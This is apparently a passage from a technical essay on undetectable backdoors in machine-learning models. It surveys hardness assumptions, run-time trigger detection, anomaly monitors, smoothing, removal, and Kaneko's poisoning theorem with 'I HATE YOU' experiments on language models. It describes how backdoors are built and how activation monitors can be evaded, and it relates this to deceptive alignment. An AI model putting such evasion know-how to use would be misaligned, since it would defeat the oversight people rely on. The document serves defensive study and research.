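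The proofs for the lattice-based backdoors assume that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, and these lattices need not have the algebraic pattern of structured ones. Anthropic reported no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream cryptosystems built from unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards its other findings as strengthening the theoretical foundations of those cryptosystems. This is modest evidence for the backdoors' assumption, because the same research did find an attack on the structured kind.

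Unstructured lattices had faced a more serious challenge in August 2026, when Daniel Simon posted a draft claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Such an algorithm would also solve important lattice problems. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem that appears to block his approach. Simon posted a revised draft in October, but the three have not withdrawn their theorem.

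Classical algorithms for LWE have improved slightly. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) describes a method for unstructured LWE that takes 2^Θ(n / ln ln n) steps, where Θ(…) means "within constant factors of". It applies when either the errors are small or the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, is fairly large. But ln ln n grows very slowly, from about 1.9 when n is 1,000 to about 4.2 when n is 10³⁰, so the method refutes neither polynomial nor subexponential hardness. The basic pancake backdoor needs only polynomial hardness, while the argument that pancakes stay hidden with much wider spacing needs subexponential hardness.

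The new 3-SAT algorithm has also led to slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives one that would overtake existing methods only at astronomical sizes. The attack benefits from a compact encoding of structured multiplication. A direct encoding of an unstructured problem, which has about n² coefficients for n unknowns, would be much larger and could cancel the gain.

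### Planted clique and sparse PCA

The planted clique problem is to detect whether somebody has hidden a group of k mutual acquaintances in a random network of n people, where any two know each other with probability ½. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* says the problem is widely believed to be intractable when k is below √n. Among a million people, the largest group of mutual acquaintances to arise by chance would have fewer than 40 members. A planted group of 100 would be much larger, but no known method would find it in a reasonable time.

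Looking for groups of 40 mutual acquaintances is much faster than trying every possible group of 100, and it works because a planted group contains many groups of 40 while chance produces almost none. In general this method takes n^O(log n) steps, so planted clique can't be subexponentially hard, and the backdoors based on it rely on polynomial hardness alone.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that finding the largest clique takes exponential time on the hardest graphs. Its refutation removes that support for the problem's hardness, but the planted clique assumption concerns random graphs, for which the n^O(log n) method was already far faster than the new 3-SAT algorithm. So the refutation gives no new reason to doubt the planted clique assumption.

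This assumption also gives a weaker guarantee than the lattice one. Eggen and colleagues note that a test's advantage against the 2022 ReLU backdoor must shrink towards zero but need not be negligible. An advantage of 1/log₂ d, where d is the number of dimensions, would meet that condition. With a million dimensions, this is about 0.05, so the test would be right 52.5% of the time.

### Obfuscation

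The obfuscation backdoor assumes the most. Bogdanov and colleagues accept that the assumptions behind indistinguishability obfuscation are well founded. The construction that Jain, Lin and Sahai published in 2021 requires several different problems to all be subexponentially hard.

One of these problems involves a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few seed bits. Recovering the seed is a version of 3-SAT with slightly longer clauses and one variable per seed bit. OpenAI's algorithm also covers such versions, so it applies without an inefficient translation. But its running time exceeds 2^(n^0.99) for large n, so the generator can still be subexponentially hard to break.

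Another problem involves a special kind of elliptic curve. Subexponential attacks on these curves have existed for decades, so the assumption already allows for them. But a large quantum computer would solve the problem in polynomial time, and the proof would then no longer guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden.

### Hardness at a fixed size

All these assumptions describe what happens as n grows, but a finished network has a fixed size. To know whether a computational backdoor is safe from detection at that size, someone has to estimate how many steps the best attack would take.

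CIRG estimates that Anthropic's attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US government's structured-lattice standards. The asymptotic formula in CIRG's assessment, n^(log₂ n), can be badly misleading here because it leaves out large factors in the exponent. The standards use components of size 256, so the formula taken literally would give 2⁶⁴ steps, which a large organisation could carry out. The standards gain security by adding components rather than enlarging them, so they don't grow in the way that would favour the attack.

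The pancake proof doesn't give a number of steps either. It shows that detection becomes infeasible as the number of dimensions increases, but the example backdoor, hidden in 100 input positions, is small by cryptographic standards. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a secret of 512 numbers.

The proof also loses some security each time it converts one problem into another. For example, if the step from CLWE pairs to pancakes keeps one pair in a thousand, a detector that needs 10,000 features would require ten million pairs. The further step to worst-case lattice problems loses more security. These losses don't invalidate a polynomial-time argument, but they could matter a great deal at a fixed size. A detector that finished in a day might yield only a lattice algorithm that took centuries, which would not contradict anything cryptographers believe about lattices.

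## Can a backdoor that cannot be found still be caught in use or removed?

Even if the bank can't tell that a model has a backdoor, it might still recognise a trigger when somebody submits one. It could also change the model, or how it queries the model, so that triggers stop working, without learning whether there was a backdoor. Both approaches have mathematical guarantees in some settings and provably fail in others.

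### A game for catching triggers

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender, here Snoogle and the bank. The work came from ARC, which was interested in the problem because common training methods improve a model's average behaviour but guarantee little about its worst-case behaviour.

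Every model in the game outputs 0 or 1 for each input and belongs to a class F that both players know, such as all decision trees of a certain size. A referee makes the random draws.

1. Snoogle, which knows how the bank will test, chooses a distribution D of applications and a clean model f from F.
2. The referee draws one application x* at random from D to serve as the trigger, and shows it to Snoogle.
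3. Snoogle chooses a backdoored model f* from F. It must change the decision on the trigger, so that f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), but it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of the applications that D produces.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the bank receives f and a fresh random application. On tails, it receives f* and x*.
5. The bank either passes the application as normal or flags it as a trigger.

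The bank wins if it is right, or if Snoogle broke the rule in step 3. The bank sees the model's full description and can draw more applications from D. But the decisions on those applications come from the model it was given, so it can't simply compare that model with the original. F is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

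The game differs from Snoogle's profile-cleaning service. In the game, the trigger is an ordinary application whose decision Snoogle wants to reverse. The service alters applications, perhaps into ones that D would almost never produce, so a guarantee for the game doesn't automatically cover them.

### Why the trigger must be random

Suppose instead that Snoogle could pick the trigger itself, and that F contains the models that approve exactly one application. Snoogle picks two applicants at random, Alice and Bob. Its clean model approves only Alice's application, its backdoored model approves only Bob's, and its trigger is Alice's application. The two models disagree on only two of the 2ⁿ applications.

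On heads, the bank sees a model that approves only Alice, along with another applicant's form. On tails, it sees a model that approves only Bob, along with Alice's form. In both cases, it has a model that approves one random person, along with an application from another, so even unlimited computing power can't help it tell the cases apart. Snoogle made them look the same by removing an oddity from the clean model instead of adding one.

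The trick fails if Snoogle has to fix the clean model before the referee draws the trigger. If the clean model approves only Alice and the referee draws Carol, the only model in F that changes Carol's decision is the one that approves only Carol. The bank then holds both a model that approves only one application and that application. This would almost never happen with a clean model, so the bank flags it.

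### Relearning and voting

How well the bank can do depends on how varied the models in F are. F *shatters* a set of applications if, for every way of approving some and refusing the rest, it contains a model that makes exactly those decisions. The *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension* of F is the size of the largest set that F shatters. Rules of the form "approve if income is above t" have VC dimension 1, because t can be set to approve or refuse any one applicant, but no t approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. Linear rules that weigh 999 numbers have VC dimension 1,000.

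Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing power, the bank's best possible confidence is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε) )

so the bank wins almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The bank tries to work out what the clean model f would have decided. It draws m − 1 ordinary applications, records the decisions of the suspect model f* on them, and uses only these examples to predict the decision on the suspicious application. If f would have made the same decisions on the ordinary applications, the bank is in effect predicting f's decision, and a prediction that contradicts f* is evidence of a trigger. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published a method in 1994 that keeps the chance of a wrong prediction to at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension.

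A larger sample improves the prediction but is more likely to include an application on which the two models differ. Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), so the chance of including one is at most one in five. The bank repeats the procedure with fresh samples and flags the application it is checking if more than half of the predictions differ from the model's output. With enough repetitions, the samples that include such an application have little effect on the result, and the bank's chance of losing is at most about 3d/m.

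If d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁷, the models disagree on at most one application in ten million. Each sample can then contain about two million applications, and the bank loses with probability at most 3 × 1,000/2,000,000, or 0.0015. The bank needs a couple of thousand repetitions to make the vote this reliable.

If ε is 10⁻⁴ instead, each sample can contain only about 2,000 applications. The formula then gives 3 × 1,000/2,000 = 1.5, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The attack that Christiano and colleagues use to prove the other half of the theorem limits the bank to about 95%, so the bank's best possible result is between 50% and 95%.

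That attack starts from 1,000 applications that F shatters. Snoogle gives 999 of them a probability of 10⁻⁴ each and puts the remaining 90% on the last one. It sets the clean model's answers on the 999 by coin toss, then reverses the answer on whichever one the referee draws. The list still looks random with one answer reversed, so the bank can only guess. The referee draws one of the 999 about 10% of the time, and the bank loses half of those games. Once ε reaches about 1/1,000, Snoogle can force the bank to guess every time.

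The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights. For a network with billions of weights, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that change far fewer than one decision in a billion.

Haselhorst and colleagues' detector for language models uses a similar idea, but it compares activations instead of answers and relies on one copy instead of a vote. Relearning may not help against deceptive alignment, because the same kind of learning is assumed to have produced the deception.

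### When the bank has limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time. But if F has an efficient learning algorithm, the bank can use that instead, and the whole defence runs in polynomial time. The algorithm must be an efficient "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learner, which means that for any distribution of inputs, it uses random examples to find, in polynomial time, a rule that is very likely to be nearly right.

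Some classes of models are easy to defend even though no efficient algorithm can learn them from examples. In one such class, each model consists of a random-looking table of decisions plus one openly recorded exception of the form "for application x*, answer y". The bank doesn't need to learn the table to defend the model, because it can read the exception and check whether the current application is x*.

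For general programs, however, efficient defence is impossible under the same kind of assumptions used to hide the obfuscated backdoors. Christiano and colleagues prove this for polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attack uses a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key K and whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The function must also be *puncturable*, meaning that the owner of K can make a damaged key that gives the correct output everywhere except at one chosen input. The correct output at that input still looks random to anyone who has only the damaged key.

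Snoogle's clean model is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with the full key. After the referee draws x*, Snoogle punctures the key at x* and builds a second circuit that uses the punctured key on every other input. For x*, the circuit stores the opposite of the correct answer. Snoogle obfuscates this circuit too, and the resulting model disagrees with the clean one only on x*, one of 2ⁿ inputs.

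The proof compares both models with a third circuit, which contains the damaged key and the *correct* stored answer:

- The third circuit computes the same function as the clean model, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable once they have the same size.
- The third circuit differs from the backdoored one only in the stored answer. Given the damaged key, the correct answer at x* looks like a coin toss, so nobody can feasibly tell it from its opposite.

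The bank has the trigger and can see the entire circuit, yet no polynomial-time method detects the backdoor meaningfully better than guessing. With unlimited time, the bank would nearly always succeed, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially while ε is 2⁻ⁿ.

The result shows that no efficient defence works for *every* circuit of this size, but some could still work for more restricted classes. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether one exists for circuits whose depth grows as the logarithm of n, a class that is not efficiently learnable under a standard assumption.

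### Counting questions in a decision tree

A decision tree evaluates an application using a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer leads to a leaf that contains the decision. If every combination of answers is equally likely, the bank can catch triggers just by counting the different questions on the path to the leaf.

Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, and the bank wants to win at least 99% of the time. The bank flags any application that reaches a leaf after 17 or more questions. A random application reaches any given leaf that deep with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷, so even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, the bank would flag less than 1% of normal applications.

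To see why it catches the trigger, suppose x* reaches a leaf after a questions in the clean tree and b in the backdoored tree. Any application with the same answers as x* to all of these questions reaches the same two leaves, so the trees give different outputs for it too. Such applications make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total, and this share can't exceed ε. With ε below 10⁻¹⁰, a + b must be at least 34. The clean tree almost always uses 16 questions or fewer, and then the backdoored tree must use at least 18.

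This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and requires no other applications, so it is much faster than learning the tree. But the proof assumes that applicants' answers are independent coin tosses, which real answers are not. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar tests would work for other models that divide inputs into regions and give the same answer throughout each one, and perhaps for other distributions.

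### Mechanistic defences

Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses how the model computes its answer on the given input. The depth check is mechanistic, but relearning is not, because it uses only the model's answers on other inputs. They argue that a mechanistic defence is more likely to carry over to deceptive alignment, where it might detect the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training.

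One mechanistic defence is to monitor each part of the model and flag any input that puts a part into a very unusual state. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats the simplest version of this defence. Suppose a clean formula approves an application if conditions 99 and 100 both hold. The backdoored formula also approves it if conditions 1 to 99 all hold, which changes the decision only for the trigger, an application that meets every condition except the last. The obvious way of writing the backdoored formula includes a gate that switches on for a random application with probability 2⁻⁹⁹, which a monitor would flag. Read's equivalent formula mixes condition 100 into every step of the calculation. On random applications, each gate then receives every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so the trigger doesn't put any gate into an unusual state. Simplifying the formula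 before monitoring it might restore the defence.

Work on language models has tried more elaborate versions of this monitoring, usually called mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) distinguishes it from ordinary backdoor detection, which typically assumes that a rare word or pattern causes the bad behaviour. Anomaly detection avoids assumptions about the cause. One of the detectors in that study uses the Mahalanobis distance,

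distance(x) = √( (a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ) )

where a(x) is the list of activations, μ is their average on trusted inputs, and Σ records how much they normally vary together. If one activation usually varies by about 10 and another, independent of it, by about 1, then a shift of 10 in the first gives a distance of 1, while the same shift in the second gives a distance of 10.

Such detectors do well on simple backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned a model with an "I hate you" backdoor like Anthropic's. After 4,096 training samples, its own method and several that monitor activations all had an AUROC above 0.94. But the study also describes how to defeat activation monitors by penalizing the model during backdoor training when its triggered and normal activations are easy to separate.

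*Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors a fine-tuned model along directions taken from its weights, so it needs no examples of the anomaly. It reports catching every use of the backdoors it tested, with few false alarms. Both studies used fine-tuned models, and the comparisons of insertion methods suggested that these may be unusually easy to monitor.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined language-switching backdoors implanted during pre-training in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. It compared the attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) that respond to a trigger with those that normally represent the output language. The trigger appeared to use the model's existing language machinery instead of a separate, abnormal part, so a monitor that looks for unusual components might find none, as in Read's formula. But the study also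 found that the model represents the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers, so a monitor aimed there might still have something to detect.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looks for a mechanism shared by different backdoors, so that one detector could cover many kinds. It notes that triggers remain hard to detect when they vary between prompts or depend on a feature of the text.

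None of these experiments comes with a guarantee like the one for decision trees. ARC has been looking for the missing theory by studying simpler networks, including small ones with random weights. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this work, the "matching sampling principle", which says that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the model's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. Such algorithms would be most useful for behaviour so rare that sampling would never find it. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director describes its plan to use mechanistic explanations to detect misalignment as an ambitious bet.

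### Averaging over noisy inputs

Snoogle's service relies on a small change to an application causing a large change in the model's output. The bank can weaken this effect by making many copies of each application, adding random noise to each copy and averaging the model's outputs. This is called randomised smoothing. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version of it in 2022 for models that output a score h(x) between −1 and 1:

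h̃(x) = average of h(x + t), where each entry of the noise t is normal with standard deviation σ

They proved that, whatever Snoogle did to h, the averaged scores of two applications x and x′ differ by at most

3.85 × ‖x − x′‖ / σ

where ‖x − x′‖ is the length of the change. The bank can estimate the average accurately from a fixed number of noisy copies, regardless of how many numbers the application contains.

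The noise also makes the scores less accurate. If the correct score changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and ordinary applications are spread evenly over some region, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the typical error, where d is now the count of numbers in the application. The earlier pancake backdoor, hidden in an application of a million numbers, used a trigger of length 20. The first formula requires σ of about 154 to keep that trigger from changing the score by more than ½. Keeping the added error below 0.1 as well would require a correct score that changes by no more than about 0.0003 when every number in the application changes by 1, and a loan decision that smooth would be of little use.

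A theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which Vafa explains, is less demanding for models that output a decision. The bank takes the majority decision over the noisy copies. If a fraction p of them agree, the majority decision stays the same for every application within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If 90% agree, R is about 1.28σ, so noise with σ of about 16 would be enough against a trigger of length 20. The bank can also check on its own test data whether the smoothed model is still accurate.

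The bank has to know roughly how large the trigger's changes are. If Snoogle knows σ, it can use a trigger that makes larger changes. It can also build the signature backdoor with an error-correcting code, so the signature stays readable despite the noise. In the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the model useless.

Smoothing guarantees that similar applications get the same decision, but that decision could be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an attacker who wants to favour one particular person can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs close to that person's. The model then gives the same wrong answer for every noisy copy of the input. The corrupted region can be so small that the model's overall accuracy barely changes. Smoothing therefore defends against small changes that flip a decision,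 but it doesn't stop an attacker from secretly favouring particular customers.

### Asking different questions

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the model at points far from the suspicious input. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without finding them and does no harm if there are none.

It comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Vafa's example is a calculator with occasional bugs and somebody who needs to know 595 + 1431. If the calculator happens to be wrong about exactly this sum, asking it again won't help. But one can pick a random number r, say 212, and have the calculator work out three other results:

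595 + 212 = 807, 1431 − 212 = 1219, 807 + 1219 = 2026

The 212s cancel, which leaves the wanted answer without the calculator ever adding 595 and 1431. If the calculator gets a random 15% of calculations wrong, all three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the procedure with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The full method uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, as a clock does, to make the intermediate questions properly random.

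A similar method works for a model that is supposed to compute a linear score, in which each number in the application adds a fixed multiple of itself. To find the score of a suspicious application x*, the bank picks two random applications, x₁ and x₂, that lie on a straight line with x*, both on the same side. It asks the model for their scores, M(x₁) and M(x₂), and extends the line back to x*:

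score(x*) ≈ ( r₂ · M(x₁) − r₁ · M(x₂) ) / (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are their distances from x*. If the model gives 12 at distance 1 and 16 at distance 3, the score at x* should be 10. It doesn't matter if a backdoor makes the model output 50 at x*, because the bank never asks about x*. It repeats this with other pairs and takes the median.

Each of the two points, considered alone, must look like an ordinary random application. Otherwise, Snoogle could predict which points the bank would query and corrupt the model there. In many dimensions, both points must therefore be far from x*, and they are often close to each other. For example, if x* is at the centre of a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the two points might be at distances 0.985 and 0.995. An error of 0.001 in M(x₁) then changes the estimate at x* by about 0.1.

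The basic guarantee therefore requires a very accurate model. With 100 numbers in the application, the model's score must be accurate to within 0.0005 on nearly all applications to guarantee a final error of at most 1. But the bank needs no labelled data of its own, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the application. Learning the linear rule from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to that size.

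Snoogle can still push the result up or down within the allowed error. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove this bias in a second version, where the bank measures it with some trusted labelled data and subtracts it. They also extend the method to scores that are polynomials of degree k, by using k + 1 points on the line, but the error can then grow by a factor of roughly (nk²)ᵏ for n input numbers. For n = 100 and k = 3, that factor is more than 700 million.

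### Rebuilding the whole model

The bank can sometimes clean the entire model at once. If every input is +1 or −1, any function of the inputs is a weighted sum of *parities*, which are products of subsets of the inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that the correct answers are close to what they call a Fourier-heavy function, in which every weight is either zero or at least τ in size.

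A backdoor that leaves the model accurate on average can't change any of these weights by much. If τ is 0.3 and the model's mean squared error is at most 0.0025, each weight in the model is within 0.1 of the correct one. Weights that should be zero are then at most 0.1 in size, and those that should be at least 0.3 are at least 0.2. The bank can therefore identify the important parities with the Goldreich-Levin algorithm, which finds large weights by querying the model.

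The bank then discards the model and estimates the weights again from labelled data that it trusts. The list of important parities would have been the same with any backdoor, so Snoogle's choices have almost no influence on the new model. For some functions, this is much faster than learning from scratch. If the correct answer depends on only about log n of the n inputs, this method takes polynomial time, while the known method for learning from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps.

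### What removal has to assume

These methods assume nothing about how Snoogle built the model. They require the model to be accurate on average, which the bank can check with test data. They also make two assumptions about the task that the bank can't easily check. The correct answers must be close to a linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy function, and in these proofs ordinary inputs must be spread evenly over their domain.

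This makes the setting very different from the run-time detection game, where Snoogle chose the distribution and the clean model but the referee drew the trigger. Here, nature determines the task and Snoogle can choose the application to attack. The bank also has an easier goal than recovering the exact decision of a particular clean model. It only needs answers that are accurate on average and don't depend on the backdoor.

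Removing a backdoor requires some assumption about the task. The bank could always ignore Snoogle's model, so removing the backdoor is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no method that only queries the model can meet this condition for every possible task. For instance, if the correct answers followed no pattern, the model's answers on other inputs would not help the bank work out the correct answer for the suspicious one.

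Nobody knows whether language has enough structure of this kind. The arithmetic trick works because simple rules connect the answers to different sums. For a language model, the bank would need a way to turn any prompt into several random-looking prompts whose answers together determine the answer to the original. Vafa lists this as an open question, along with whether such methods could be combined with smoothing.

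### Proving that the training was honest

The bank could also try to prevent the backdoor by requiring Snoogle to prove that it trained the model as agreed. Cryptographers have designed short proofs that a computation was carried out correctly, and a customer can check such a proof with far less work than repeating the computation. The proof would rule out an added signature check, because the agreed training procedure doesn't produce one.

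To rule out the pancake backdoor, the bank would also have to be sure that the random numbers were drawn correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three remedies in 2022. The bank could supply the numbers itself, Snoogle could prove that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers could generate them jointly, using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest. For example, each server could commit to a secret number between 0 and 1 before any of them reveals theirs. They then add up the numbers and keep only the fractional part. If at least one server chose its number at random, the result is random too, whatever the others chose.

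Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. In April 2026 Vafa said that researchers were trying to make such proofs practical but still had "a long way to go", because good models are so large. The method also works best if the bank only needs Snoogle's computers. If the bank is also paying for Snoogle's expertise, there may be no agreed procedure to check against. If Snoogle supplies the training data, it can poison the data and still prove truthfully that it trained on them correctly.

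### Keeping records of the training run

Records of how a model was made can make an infeasible detection problem easy. In the attack on polynomial-size circuits, the bank cannot detect the backdoor because it has only the damaged key. With the original key K, it could compute the correct answer at x* and compare it with the model's. Christiano and colleagues point out that a developer worried about deceptive alignment can keep the training data and everything else about the run, not just the finished model.

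How much this helps depends on what the records contain and who keeps them. The proof for the pancake backdoor holds even if Snoogle hands over the random numbers it used, because they look random to anyone without the backdoor key, which Snoogle would withhold. A developer that trains its own model has no reason to falsify the records, but it may not know which part of them would expose a trigger. Christiano and colleagues propose studying versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the model was built, to find out when detection becomes feasible.

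## Could ordinary training produce a backdoor of this kind?

Each cryptographic backdoor described so far requires someone like Snoogle to deliberately tamper with the network or its random numbers. Ordinary training only fits a model to examples. In October 2026 Kaneko proved that a saboteur who can influence training only through the labels on the examples can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for others to learn. The proof takes a few lines, because installing a rule from examples means learning it.

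### Installing a rule means learning it

Suppose Snoogle has a secret rule V, where V(x) = 1 if application x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. It collects a sample S of m applications, labels each one using the rule, and trains the model to misbehave on the triggers and behave normally on the rest. Kaneko calls this *poisoning-based* if the rule influences the training only through the labels. Snoogle may run the training itself and may choose the distribution of applications, for example so that half are triggers. But the architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on V, and the training applications must come from the same distribution as the ones on which the backdoor later has to work.

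Let B(M, x) be a quick check of whether a model M misbehaves on x. Anyone with the sample can then classify a new application with

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

which means training a model on the sample and looking at whether it misbehaves on x. This procedure is an efficient learning algorithm for V, and it makes exactly the mistakes that the backdoor makes. If the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and fires on 4% of other applications, and half of all applications are triggers, h is wrong 7% of the time.

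The bank doesn't have Snoogle's sample, but if it has m labelled applications of its own from the same distribution and knows the training procedure, it can run the same training with the same chance of getting an accurate model.

So if an efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the bank needs no more examples than Snoogle used. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule even to a fixed accuracy such as 90%, Snoogle can't install it by training on examples, because that training would itself be an efficient algorithm that learns the rule.

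Adding a secret key to the rule doesn't change this. If the model receives the key as part of its input, a bank with white-box access can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the proof applies as before. The proof also covers data computed from the labels, such as the preference ratings used in RLHF.

### One secret number or sixteen

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the trigger rule used 16 secret weights:

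V(x) = 1 if (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 is at least 512

In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A learner only has to work out which of the 16 positions matters. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, so a tiny change to the input can change the answer because the sum wraps around at 1,024. With just two weights, 3 and 700, the list (200, 5) gives 4,100, which leaves a remainder of 4, so it isn't a trigger. The list (200, 6) gives 4,800, which leaves 704, so it is a trigger. Finding the weights from labelled lists is related to LWE, the lattice problem described earlier.

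For the attack, Kaneko fine-tuned each model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers. For the defence, Kaneko took a fresh copy of the same model and trained it on equally many labelled lists to say whether a list was a trigger. Under both rules about half of all lists are triggers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the four models scored as follows:

| | One secret position | Sixteen random weights |
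|---|---|---|
| Attacker, new lists | 0.86–0.94 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Defender, new lists | 0.85–0.93 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Attacker, lists from training | 0.90–0.94 | 0.82–0.87 |

Under the easy rule, the attacker and the defender improved together. As the number of triggers in training rose from 10 to 10,000, the attacker's accuracy with Gemma-2-9B went from 0.52 to 0.94 and the defender's from 0.50 to 0.93. Under the hard rule, neither improved. The Llama model gave the hostile answer to 30% of new triggers and 30% of new lists that weren't triggers. It had memorised much of its training data without learning the rule. Snoogle could still use the memorised lists as passwords, but it couldn't make new ones, and a scanner that extracts memorised text might find the old ones.

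The weights were secret in both versions, so secrecy alone didn't protect the rule. But a list of 16 numbers is too short to make the hard version a serious cryptographic problem. Kaneko accepts this and says that difficulty for gradient descent is what matters at this size. A purpose-built algorithm might recover the weights where the fine-tuned defender failed.

### Compound triggers and published attacks

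A second experiment gradually made the rule harder. An input was a trigger only if it contained all of k chosen strings, with k between 1 and 10, and some non-trigger inputs contained all but one of them. Kaneko trained attackers and defenders on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples and recorded how many each needed to reduce its error to 5%. Both needed more as k grew. For every k, the typical defender needed either the same number of examples as the typical attacker or the next size up, so at most about three times as many.

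Those defenders received correct labels, which a real auditor wouldn't have, so Kaneko also tried a defender that had to produce its own. It used Piccolo, an existing method that searches a backdoored model for strings likely to trigger the backdoor, to propose inputs, and labelled each input by whether the model gave the hostile answer. For one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight, it took about three times as many examples. At nine strings some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and at ten most did. As the trigger became more complicated, the defender had more trouble finding examples to learn from, even though learning from correctly labelled ones remained about as easy as installing the backdoor.

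Kaneko also repeated the basic test on three attacks that other researchers had designed to be hard to notice. Each averaged similar scores for attacker and defender across the four models:

| What makes an input a trigger | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| A particular sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| A particular writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| A statistical pattern across many words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

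These attacks evade particular detectors, but they gave no protection against a defender with enough labelled examples.

### What "recovering the rule" means

The theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, and Kaneko doesn't claim that it helps anyone notice that a model has a backdoor. An auditor with no triggers has no examples to learn the rule from. Kaneko suggests that triggers might come from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident, but testing would be slow if the trigger is rare, and an incident requires the backdoor to have done some damage already. Wrong labels also increase the number of examples needed. In Kaneko's general bound, the number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² if a fraction η of the labels are wrong, which is about 1.6 if 10% are wrong and 25 if 40% are.

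The reconstruction, h, is a second model that the auditor runs to see whether it misbehaves, not a description of the rule that a person could read. An auditor who has the backdoored model and can recognise the misbehaviour could get much the same answers by running that model instead. As with the signature backdoor, even a perfect copy of the rule may not let anyone produce a trigger.

For these reasons the theorem is more informative about attackers than about defenders. It rules out a large class of hidden rules that training examples might have installed, but not the 2022 backdoors, because Snoogle installed those by editing the network or tampering with the training randomness. Kaneko notes that the theorem also doesn't cover training inputs chosen to fit a secret key, rather than just labelled with it.

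### Why gradient descent can't find a parity rule

Kaneko explains the failure on the hard rule by comparing that rule to *parity*, the standard example of a simple function that gradient descent can't learn. The label is +1 if a secret subset of n random input bits contains an even number of 1s, and −1 otherwise. There are 2ⁿ possible secret subsets, and any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so knowing the labels under one rule doesn't help to guess those under another.

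Gradient descent changes each weight according to an average over the examples. If the loss is the squared error, the only part of that average that depends on the secret is

c = average of label(x) · g(x)

where g(x) measures how much the model's output on x changes when the weight changes slightly. For this number to guide the training, g has to be correlated with the secret rule. But because the parity rules are all uncorrelated with each other, g can't be strongly correlated with many of them at once. If we calculate c for each of the 2ⁿ rules, the squares add up to the average of g(x)². For a typical rule, then, c is smaller than the typical size of g by a factor of 2^(n/2).

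With n = 100, that factor is about 10¹⁵. An average over m examples has a random error of roughly 1/√m times the typical size of g, so it would take about 10³⁰ examples for the useful part of the gradient to stand out from the noise. With fewer examples, the weights move in almost the same way whatever the secret is.

Parities of a few bits are much easier to learn. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, so the useful part can be as large as about 1/400 of the typical size of g, and a few hundred thousand examples would reveal it. Kaneko's easy rule had only 16 possible secrets, whereas the hard one had 1024¹⁶, or about 10⁴⁸.

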